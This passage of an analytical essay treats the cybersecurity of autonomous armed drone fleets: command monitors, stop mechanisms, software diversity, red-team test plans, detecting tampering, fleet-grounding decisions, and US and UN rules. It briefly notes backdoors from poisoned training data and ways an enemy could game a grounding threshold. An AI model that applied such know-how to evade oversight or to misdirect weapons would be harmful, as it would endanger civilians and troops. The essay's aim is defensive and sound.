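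In *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) try to close this gap. They worked with MAVLink, a widely used drone command language with more than 300 commands. Some valid commands can wreck a drone if sent at the wrong moment, such as an order to open the parachute while the drone is climbing. The researchers added a monitor that checks each command against safety rules, and used seL4 to stop an intruder from bypassing it. They built the system for simulated drones, so they have yet to show that it works in real flight.

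On an armed drone, such a monitor could block any order to search outside the area the owner set before launch, even if the order came from a genuine control station. This would limit the owner's ability to change the mission, but it would also limit an intruder's.

### Stopping a drone safely

Vignard asks whether operators could repair a flawed weapon remotely, recall it or at least shut it down. A remote repair changes the drone's software, so an enemy who captures that channel can change anything. For that reason, drones should normally install updates only on the ground. A recall steers the drone and depends on navigation that the enemy may have spoofed. A shutdown command does only one thing, so it is the easiest of the three to protect and the least useful to an enemy who captures it.

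A stop command should never be able to start an attack. For example, engineers could give it a separate receiver and key, and connect it only to a switch that disarms the warhead. If nobody can rearm the warhead until the drone is back on the ground, an enemy who steals the key can disarm the drone but can't use it to attack. If 1,000 drones shared one key, though, an enemy who stole it could disarm them all. If the drones were split evenly among 20 control stations, each with its own key, one stolen key would disarm only 50.

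A drone is still dangerous after its warhead is disarmed, because it is a heavy object in the air. Over a field it can land, but over a city it may be safer to fly to an empty area first. Similarly, when the nuclear plant at Three Mile Island failed in 1979, an automatic safety system stopped the chain reaction, but the core was still hot and needed cooling.

It's harder to decide what a drone should do when it loses contact. An enemy with a jammer can defeat the fleet if the drones always disarm, or remove human supervision if they always carry on. Cofer and colleagues required their aircraft to have a planned response to a lost link, but the best response for an armed drone depends on the mission. The drone could attack only targets that a person had already approved, or continue for a fixed time and then disarm. In the earlier example, a limit of three minutes would keep wrong strikes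 to about 50.

### Checks before firing

Just before each attack, a small separate computer could check whether the drone is inside the permitted area, whether the time limit has passed, whether a stop command has arrived and whether a second sensor confirms the target. It wouldn't need to recognise targets such as trucks itself, so its software could be short enough to prove correct. But it would need its own map and its own estimate of position, because an attacker who falsified shared ones could also defeat its check on the permitted area.

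The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado had three protections: its target-identification software, a friend-or-foe system meant to recognise allied aircraft, and a person who had to approve the shot. If each had failed independently one time in ten, all three would have failed together one time in 1,000. But the friend-or-foe system was known to perform poorly in exercises. If it failed half the time, the combined rate would rise to one in 200, and if the crew also approved whatever the computer recommended, to one in 20. These rates are invented, but they show how quickly a weapon can lose the benefit of several checks.

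### New work on verified software

DARPA is now trying to get verified software into ordinary weapons. Its deputy director, Rob McHenry, declared at a meeting in June 2025 that "today is the last day of the cyber-vulnerability era" (Daigle, 2025, *DARPA convenes colloquium to advance rigorous cybersecurity techniques*). *CORRECT BY CONSTRUCTION FOR LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025), an article for the US Army, cites a more modest DARPA estimate that broad use of these methods would eliminate 80% to 90% of the military's cyber vulnerabilities.

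Removing most of a weapon's flaws would still leave attackers with a good chance of finding one. Suppose a drone has 50 flaws and an enemy has a 10% chance of finding each one in time. The enemy will almost certainly find at least one. If the owner removes 80% of the flaws, the chance falls to 65%, and if the owner removes 90%, it falls to 41%. Methods for removing flaws are most valuable when they also limit what an intruder can do with the flaws that remain.

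The Army tried this in 2024 on the MRZR, a light off-road vehicle. According to Mills and colleagues, a red team that had hacked the vehicle still couldn't make it do anything its operator hadn't approved. They add that the methods are "not a silver bullet" and that AI gives enemies new ways to corrupt data and exploit algorithms.

The most useful evidence about how much time, money and expertise the tools require will probably come from work on the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) describes a project with the Air Force, lasting about 24 months, that will measure all three. It should finish around the middle of 2027. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* page describes smaller, 18-month projects in which a red team attacks a system before and after engineers apply the tools. That comparison would be better evidence than a single successful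 demonstration, but DARPA doesn't appear to have published any results yet.

The agency also seems to accept that not every weapon needs the same protection. In May 2026 it asked for ideas on matching the level of assurance to the mission and the cost, according to *Levels of Resilience through Formal Methods* (2026).

### What varied software can and can't do

Even well-protected software may have a flaw, and in the example fleet one flaw affects all 1,000 drones. The owner could instead run four different versions, each on 250 drones. Suppose an enemy attacks every version and has a 30% chance of breaking each one, independently of the others. The chance of losing the whole fleet is then 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8%, compared with 30% if all the drones run the same version.

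Variety changes how the losses are distributed but not the average loss, which is 300 drones with either one version (0.3 × 1,000) or four (4 × 0.3 × 250).

| Drones lost | Chance with one version | Chance with four versions |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 70% | 24% |
| 250 | – | 41% |
| 500 | – | 26% |
| 750 | – | 8% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 0.8% |

Whether four versions are better than one depends on how many drones the owner needs. If 500 are enough to defend a port, four versions leave enough drones 92% of the time, compared with 70% for one version. If the owner needs at least 750, four versions leave enough 65% of the time, so one version is slightly better, still at 70%. Variety suits an army that can tolerate frequent partial losses but not the loss of all its drones at once.

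The average loss does fall if the enemy can't attack every version. An enemy with only enough specialists to attack one version would destroy 75 drones on average instead of 300. Each version is also a less attractive target under the expected-gain formula, because fewer drones share it.

Shared parts can undo most of the benefit of variety. Suppose each of four versions still has a 30% chance of failing, but that includes a 10% chance that the enemy breaks a component they all use. The chance of losing the whole fleet rises from 0.8% to about 10%. The component could be a chip, a recognition model, the update server or a command language. Amorim and colleagues note that two widely used autopilot programs, ArduPilot and PX4, both use MAVLink and inherit its vulnerabilities. An army that split its drones between the two programs would have less variety than it appeared to.

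Four versions also take more work, because engineers have to build and test most new features four times and make the versions work together. If the same number of engineers has to maintain all four, each version may become less secure. If the chance of breaking each one rises from 30% to 40%, the chance of losing everything is still only 2.6%, but the average loss rises from 300 drones to 400. Two versions may be a better compromise for a small army. If the chance of breaking each one stays at 30%, having two cuts the chance of losing everything to 9%.

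Some armies may get a variety of drones without planning for it. According to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, the Pentagon intends to buy about 60,000 small drones from the nine winners of a recent competition. That is an average of almost 6,700 drones per company. How much protection this provides depends on how much hardware and software the companies' drones share.

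### Can cheap drones afford this?

Such protections may suit a helicopter but make small attack drones too expensive or too slow to build. Broadband Breakfast puts the cost of a fibre-optic drone at a couple of hundred dollars. HACMS added a second computer to its quadcopter, and *Cybflight* (2026), a paper on autopilots for research drones, notes that extra computers add weight, wiring and cost and use more power. The paper's own drone runs all its flight software on one chip and still flew at 113 kilometres an hour. It also uses Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. Rust is a cheap protection, but the design combines everything into one program, so it lacks the separation that stopped the HACMS red team.

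The objection is stronger for hardware than for software. A $50 chip adds $50 to the cost of every drone, however many an army buys. A software proof that costs $10 million adds $10,000 per drone in a fleet of 1,000, but only $50 per drone in a fleet of 200,000, roughly the number the Pentagon wants by 2027. Armies often buy the cheapest drones in the largest numbers, so the cost of secure software per drone can be lowest for those drones.

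Owners can also compare the price of a protection with the risk it reduces. Suppose it raises the cost of a drone by 10%, so the same money buys 909 drones instead of 1,000. If an unprotected fleet has a 30% chance of being lost entirely, the owner would keep 700 of the 1,000 drones on average. The protection is worth buying if it cuts that chance below 23%, because 77% of 909 is also about 700.

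Delay is a more serious problem. According to DARPA, testing a typical software upgrade for an older weapon can take 12 to 18 months. Harper reports that the Pentagon's drone competitions are about six months apart, so a company that spent two years proving its software correct could miss four of them. In Ukraine, getting a flawed drone this month may save more lives than waiting until next year for a secure one.

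Engineers can avoid much of the delay by proving only the parts that rarely change. The stop mechanism and the programs that separate the partitions and check signatures can stay the same for years, while developers replace the recognition model every week. Mills and colleagues argue that verified software would also need fewer updates, so weapons could operate longer without a network connection.

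AI should reduce the work of writing the proofs. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* describes a system in which a language model writes proofs for seL4, and *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that checking software by machine is now essential to productivity instead of an added expense. A computer can check each proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. But people still have to decide what to prove, and the crossed boundary in HACMS came from that step.

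An army that can't afford all these protections should probably start with signed updates and a signing key kept offline. These add no weight, and they protect the update system, through which an attacker could reach all 1,000 drones. Separate stop codes and launching in groups also cost little. A single-use drone with a small warhead and a 20-minute battery may need little more. A reusable aircraft that carries several missiles and can search for hours needs much stronger protection, and a second computer would add little to its price.

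## Fielding weapons that may already be compromised

Even an army that has built every protection it can can't be sure that an enemy hasn't already hacked its drones. An intruder may have got in through a supplier before the factory assembled the first drone, and may be waiting for a war to use that access. The army therefore has to decide how to use weapons that are probably sound but may be compromised.

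The main American policy on such weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), accepts some risk that they are compromised. It lists enemy cyberattacks and infiltration of suppliers among the causes of weapon failure, along with coding errors and human mistakes. It requires the military to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to an acceptable level, but says this doesn't mean never attacking.

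### What a red team should try before approval

The directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before full development and before fielding. At the second review, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check that the cybersecurity measures are in place and that testers have tried the weapon under realistic conditions, "including possible adversary actions". Engineers must also run repeated cyber tests, but the directive sets no minimum length for them.

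A test that starts outside the network mostly measures how hard it is to break in, but the owner also needs to know how much damage an intruder could do once inside. Testers should therefore be given access at the start of some tests, as DARPA's red team was when it started inside the helicopter's camera software. For the example fleet, a list of these tests might look like this.

| Testers start with | They try to |
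|---|---|
| An account on the update server | Install altered software on all 1,000 drones |
| A planning computer | Send drones outside the permitted area |
| A captured drone | Find a secret that also works on other drones |
| One control station | Take over drones that belong to the other 19 |
| A part from a dishonest supplier | Disable the stop command |
| A jammer | Make drones carry on when they should disarm |
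| Objects to place in front of the camera | Cause enough wrong strikes to ground the fleet |

The owner can then set a standard the weapon must meet, such as that testers with any one of these advantages can't misdirect more than 50 drones. Nobody can show that a weapon is unhackable, but a red team can test a limit like that. The owner should also run some tests without warning the operators, to learn how long they take to notice an intruder and whether they can stop the fleet.

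Some weapons don't need the senior reviews, though they still need testing. One exception covers supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, probably including air-defence batteries such as the Patriot. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the reviews of any particular weapon, so outsiders can't tell how often weapons fail them.

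### How many to field, and where

If the fleet passes, its owner can send all 1,000 drones to the front or start with 100. Starting small is a good way to find ordinary faults. After 300 flights without a wrong attack, the owner can be about 95% confident that wrong attacks happen on fewer than 1% of flights.

That reasoning doesn't work for sabotage. An intruder who is waiting for an offensive will leave the first 300 flights alone, and has more reason to wait if the fleet is still growing. Starting small limits the damage an intruder can do, but a first month without incidents is weak evidence that there is no intruder.

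The army can also keep 200 drones in storage, disconnected from the update server and loaded with software that engineers checked before the war. Someone who later breaks into the server can't alter these drones, so the army could still use them if it had to ground the rest. But the stored drones don't receive software fixes, and an enemy may still know their old flaws.

Early missions should take place where there are few civilians and none of the owner's troops, and should stay within the limits on flight time worked out earlier. The Department of Defense directive requires a weapon to finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, to stop or get an operator's input. A drone without a control link has to stop because it can't receive that input.

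### Who may send updates in wartime

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, limits who may change an AI system that American troops depend on. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or enemy can disable such a system, or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer that finds a flaw therefore can't repair the whole fleet on its own. The government needs someone available at any hour to approve repairs, because the weapons may stay vulnerable until it does.

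Trying an update on 20 drones before sending it to the rest is safer, but it takes time. Suppose 1% of updates are faulty or malicious and a two-day trial catches 70% of those, so the trial stops a bad update 0.7% of the time. If the enemy has a 0.2% chance per day of doing equal harm through the unrepaired flaw, the delay adds a risk of only about 0.4%, and the trial is worthwhile. If the enemy is already using the flaw and the daily chance is 5%, the delay adds about 10%, and the owner should update every drone at once.

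The directive contains the same tension. It requires a demonstration, before a weapon is fielded, that its owner can reprogram it quickly enough to correct bad behaviour. But after each change, testers must check that the weapon's critical safety features still work, and a substantial change to its algorithms or targets can require a new senior review.

AI-assisted programming will probably make updates more frequent. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the Pentagon's rules for it took effect on 8 September. If AI cuts the time needed to write an update from weeks to hours, testing and approval will account for most of the remaining delay, and commanders will be tempted to shorten those too.

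### How to detect tampering

Technicians can compare a drone's software with a reference copy kept offline. They need to read the drone's memory with separate equipment, because malicious code could make the drone report that everything is normal.

Checking a random sample works well only if the tampering is widespread. If an intruder has altered 50 of the 1,000 drones, inspecting 20 gives about a 65% chance of finding at least one, and inspecting 60 gives about 96%. If the intruder has altered only five, inspecting 60 gives just a 27% chance. This check will also miss backdoors from poisoned training data.

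The other source of evidence is the weapon's behaviour. The directive requires that, before a weapon is fielded, a monitoring system be in place to identify changes in its surroundings, data and use that might cause failures. Monitoring single-use drones is difficult because impact destroys their records. To learn why a drone chose a target, its owner needs a record that was transmitted before impact or stored somewhere that survives the explosion. If the drone has no antennas, investigators may have only the wreckage, the planning computers and the drones still on the ground.

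### Who can ground a fleet

Anyone working at a control station should be able to stop its 50 drones without asking permission. Grounding all 1,000 is a much bigger decision, since troops may be relying on them that night. The commander who uses the drones knows best how a grounding would affect operations, but also has the strongest reason to dismiss signs of a hack. An army could let that commander pause the fleet for a few hours and leave any longer grounding to a more senior officer who has separate investigators.

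The Department of Defense directive names the officials who approve a weapon for use, but not anyone who can suspend its use afterwards. It does require that people be able to switch off deployed AI that behaves in unintended ways. Other safety rules may assign that authority, but an army that waits until after the first wrong strike to decide who has it will lose hours.

### Three wrong strikes in an hour

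Suppose 100 of the example fleet's drones are in the air, and within an hour three of them hit a bus, a barn and one of the owner's trucks.

If three drones in a fleet of 100 attack the wrong thing within an hour, the cause could be ordinary error. If each drone normally has a 0.5% chance of making such a mistake in a given hour, at least three will do so about 1.4% of the time. Suppose the owner had previously put the chance that an enemy controlled the whole fleet's software at 1%, and that an enemy in control would cause at least three wrong strikes in a given hour half the time. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, raises the 1% to about 26%. If the owner had started at 0.1%, because nobody had seen any sign of an intruder, the result would be only about 3%.

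The owner must decide what to do during a two-day investigation. Suppose the plan is to launch 100 drones a day, divided evenly among the control stations. Half the uncompromised drones make a useful strike, half the compromised ones make a wrong strike, and the owner judges that one wrong strike cancels out ten useful ones. The table gives the net result over the two days, measured in useful strikes.

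| Decision | All drones sound | One station's 50 compromised | All 1,000 compromised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ground all 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ground the suspect station's 50 | 95 | 95 | −950 |
| Continue with all | 100 | 45 | −1,000 |

Grounding every drone is the best choice if the chance that the whole fleet is compromised is above about 9%, so at 26% the owner should ground all 1,000. At 3%, it should ground one station's drones if there is reason to suspect them, and keep the others flying. An owner in a desperate battle might consider a wrong strike only twice as bad as a useful one is good, which raises the threshold to 33%. Apart from this calculation, the law forbids an army to launch weapons that it can't direct at a military target, however useful they might be.

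Investigators can improve the estimate quickly by checking what the three drones had in common. If each of the 20 stations had five drones in the air, all three would come from the same station by chance only about once in 800 cases, so a shared station would point strongly to a problem with that station or its missions. If the 100 drones came from two stations, all three would share a station by chance about a quarter of the time, so the match would mean little.

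### How an enemy could exploit a grounding rule

To avoid making this calculation in the middle of a battle, an owner might adopt a simple rule that grounds the fleet for two days after three wrong strikes in an hour. An enemy who learns the rule can ground the fleet without controlling 1,000 drones. It could cause three wrong strikes by misleading cameras or hacking one control station, or fake them by publishing video of strikes that never happened. In the example, grounding the fleet would prevent 100 useful strikes. If the enemy could repeat the trick every four days, the fleet would spend half its time on the ground, but the enemy would more likely save the trick for the day of an offensive.

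An enemy can also stay just below a fixed threshold. Two wrong strikes an hour would never trigger the rule, but would add up to 48 a day.

In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the American senator Ruben Gallego (2026) argued that enemies have a political reason to manipulate hastily fielded American weapons into killing an ally's soldiers or civilians. After such an incident, the ally may restrict American use of its bases or airspace. The incentive is real, though Gallego offers no evidence that anyone is acting on it and asks whether the Pentagon has looked into it.

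The best protection is to limit the disruption from a false alarm. An automatic rule could stop the fleet for one hour instead of two days, with a person deciding whether to extend the pause. The owner could ground one station or software version at a time, count only strikes that its own sensors confirm, and keep the rule's threshold secret. None of this helps if every drone runs the same software and investigators can't find the cause, because the owner has no smaller group to ground.

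### What evidence returns a fleet to service

The strongest evidence is a cause that investigators can reproduce. If they can make a drone on the ground choose the same bus, then install a repair and see the drone choose correctly, they have probably found the fault. A red team should then try to trigger the fault again by the same method. If an intruder was involved, the owner also needs to replace the signing keys and reinstall everything from offline copies, since the intruder may have left a second way in.

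Flying the drones again without incident is much weaker evidence. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of flights end in a wrong attack, the owner needs about 600 flights without one. If each flight uses up a drone, the testing would consume most of the fleet. Simulations and unarmed flights are cheaper, and under the directive, testers are to use automated tools whenever feasible after a change.

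If investigators never find the cause, the owner can still reinstall the software and return the drones to service 20 at a time, on short flights over empty country. An army short of weapons will probably do this much sooner than one at peace.

### What the rules require

Directive 3000.09 binds the American military, but it is department policy rather than law, so a defence secretary can change it. The January 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The June order gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive never had a fixed revision schedule before. No updated version appears to be public yet. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that the update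 should tighten the directive's definitions, because people use terms like "autonomous weapon" and "semi-autonomous weapon" in conflicting ways.

Congress may write some of these rules into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would make the existing review process a legal requirement. Weapons would have to let people intervene and keep records of how they chose targets, which would help investigators in a case like the three wrong strikes. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Neither had become law by 17 November, and both expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress doesn't finish a final version, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

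Many countries have joined a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, whose Article 36 requires them to determine whether international law would prohibit using a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined, but its directive requires legal reviews when the military buys or modifies an autonomous weapon. Article 36 doesn't mention cybersecurity, and lawyers normally judge a weapon by its expected use, so it is debatable how closely they have to examine what an intruder could do with it. Frequent software changes make reviews harder, because if a new recognition model counts as a modification, the example fleet might need a legal review every few weeks.

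Cyber risks have been on the agenda of the UN talks for a decade. Vignard records that in 2016 governments asked for more work on the danger that cyber operations pose to autonomous weapons. But different diplomats were discussing cyber operations in separate meetings, and the two groups had almost no contact. In 2019 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the autonomous-weapons talks take place, endorsed 11 guiding principles. One lists safeguards, "including cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing", among the things that governments should consider when they develop or buy such weapons. The principle doesn't require these safeguards, and none of the 11 is legally binding.

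The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) has since been drafting the elements of a possible agreement. The wording of its *Rolling text* (2025) is provisional until the group agrees on everything, and the text leaves its legal status open. The chair was still presenting changes in January 2026 (Acheson, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). Anews reports that the experts agreed on a set of elements before the November conference, but not on whether these should be binding.

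Most countries at the conference supported binding rules, while the United States and Russia opposed them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the experts' task is to "develop" an instrument. Türkiye had already said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the experts' references to human control create no new legal standards. The Red Cross regretted the outcome and wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, Anews reports. A weapon that an enemy can take over is unpredictable to its owner, so such a ban would need a security standard to be enforceable.

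| Rule | Wording that bears on hacking | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Design must include "anti-tamper mechanisms, and cybersecurity" | Yes, within the Pentagon, which can waive the senior reviews |
| US order of June 2026 | No "commercial entity or adversary" may be able to disable troops' AI | Yes, for federal agencies |
| US Senate bill | Weapons must be "sufficiently robust to minimize failures" | No, not yet law |
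| Article 36 legal review | None | Yes, for countries that have joined the treaty |
| UN guiding principle, 2019 | "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing" | No |
| Planned UN instrument | Not final | Undecided |

None of these rules sets a measurable standard, such as how many drones an intruder may be able to misdirect.

### Security checks in the rush to buy drones

American buying rules now put speed first. Memos that Hegseth issued in July 2025 let colonels and Navy captains buy and test small drones themselves, including commercial and 3D-printed models, and treat them as consumables that nobody has to track, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Revamps Drone Policy to Speed Battlefield Deployment*. That may suit a piloted drone with a small warhead, but an army that stops tracking its drones will find it harder to identify those with a flawed part.

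American law still bars the military from buying drones with certain Chinese-made parts, such as flight controllers, radios and cameras. The ban removes one way for a dishonest supplier to compromise a drone, but the permitted parts may be insecure too.

A memo of 28 September 2026 speeds up the approval of weapons that shoot down drones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. Services may not repeat a safety review unless something important has changed, and must accept test results from other parts of the government. Officials should grant temporary approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the weapon. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled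 counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth later issued a corrected copy. Sharing results saves scarce testers a lot of duplicate work, but if the first team misses a flaw, nobody may look again.

Hegseth also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and robots through the armed forces, with a first version due by October 2027. Its approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The mission statement doesn't mention security, but mission statements omit most details.

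A bigger concern is that people who want a weapon in service would help decide whether it is ready. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the office preparing the command will likely handle testing during development. A task force that also trains with drones and deploys them would test them for combat. Meanwhile, DOT&E, the independent test office, has lost most of its civilian posts. Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut the office's funding by two thirds.

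Ukraine lets combat units choose and order many of their drones through a government website, and manufacturers often change their designs within weeks. Ukraine has published little about how it checks the drones' software. Because many companies make the drones, Ukraine has some of the variety that the example fleet lacks. Officials accept the risk because the drones work. Drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026).

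European governments are also buying more attack drones and publishing few details of their security checks. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for connected products but exempts those made exclusively for defence, so each government has to write its requirements into its own contracts. Germany's reported grounding of its Quantum Systems drones suggests that it is willing to stop using drones it has doubts about, at least in peacetime.

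### Secure them first or field them first

Quitugua (2025) argues in *Friction, Fog, and Failure in a Software-Defined Force* that red teams should attack prototypes before the military buys them in quantity, and that the military shouldn't field a weapon that can't survive jamming, spoofing or intrusion. Quitugua, a former Marine pilot who now works in cybersecurity, adds that more than a quarter of the Pentagon's cyber posts were vacant, so the military was buying networked weapons faster than it could find people to defend them. In *Britain is racing to build killer drones*, Hellander makes a similar case for Britain and wants a person to be able to shut a weapon down at any time. Hellander runs a company that sells secure AI training and so would gain from stricter rules, but the argument doesn't depend on that. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the existing American directive an inadequate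 response to the security and legal risks.

Hegseth, the American defence secretary, argues that war is changing faster than the process that supports it. In MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, he says the lesson of Ukraine is the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", more than for any one type of drone. A weapon that spends two years in security tests may be obsolete when it arrives. Those who favour fielding weapons faster also expect the enemy to use autonomous weapons whatever anyone else does. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the American military's revised targeting doctrine suggests the pace of war and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

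Using weapons in combat reveals accidental faults faster than testing does, along with any attacks the enemy uses right away. A thousand drones will run into more strange situations in a week of fighting than a test team can invent in a year, and soldiers who depend on them will report what goes wrong. But combat doesn't reveal an exploit that the enemy is saving for later, and every lost drone gives the enemy another wreck to study.

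Whether to field drones now or secure them first depends heavily on how long the war will last. Suppose a fleet fielded today has a 30% chance of being useless because an enemy has compromised it, and six months of extra work would cut that to 10%. In a one-year war, fielding today gives an average of 70% of the use that a sound fleet fielded today would provide, while waiting gives 45% (half the war at 90%). In a two-year war the figures are 70% and 67.5%, and in a three-year war 70% and 75%. An army that is already fighting and doesn't know when the war will end therefore has good reason to field the drones now, in small groups, and repair them as it goes. This calculation assumes that compromised drones merely fail, and waiting looks better if they might attack the wrong people.

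The case for speed is weaker in peacetime, when a six-month delay loses no battles unless war breaks out before it ends. Without combat, the country also has one less way to discover its drones' flaws, while an enemy has plenty of time to look for them. But the country can still train crews with piloted versions straight away and keep the autonomous attack mode locked until the red team has finished. That mode should require a physical part that technicians install later, because an intruder could open a software lock.
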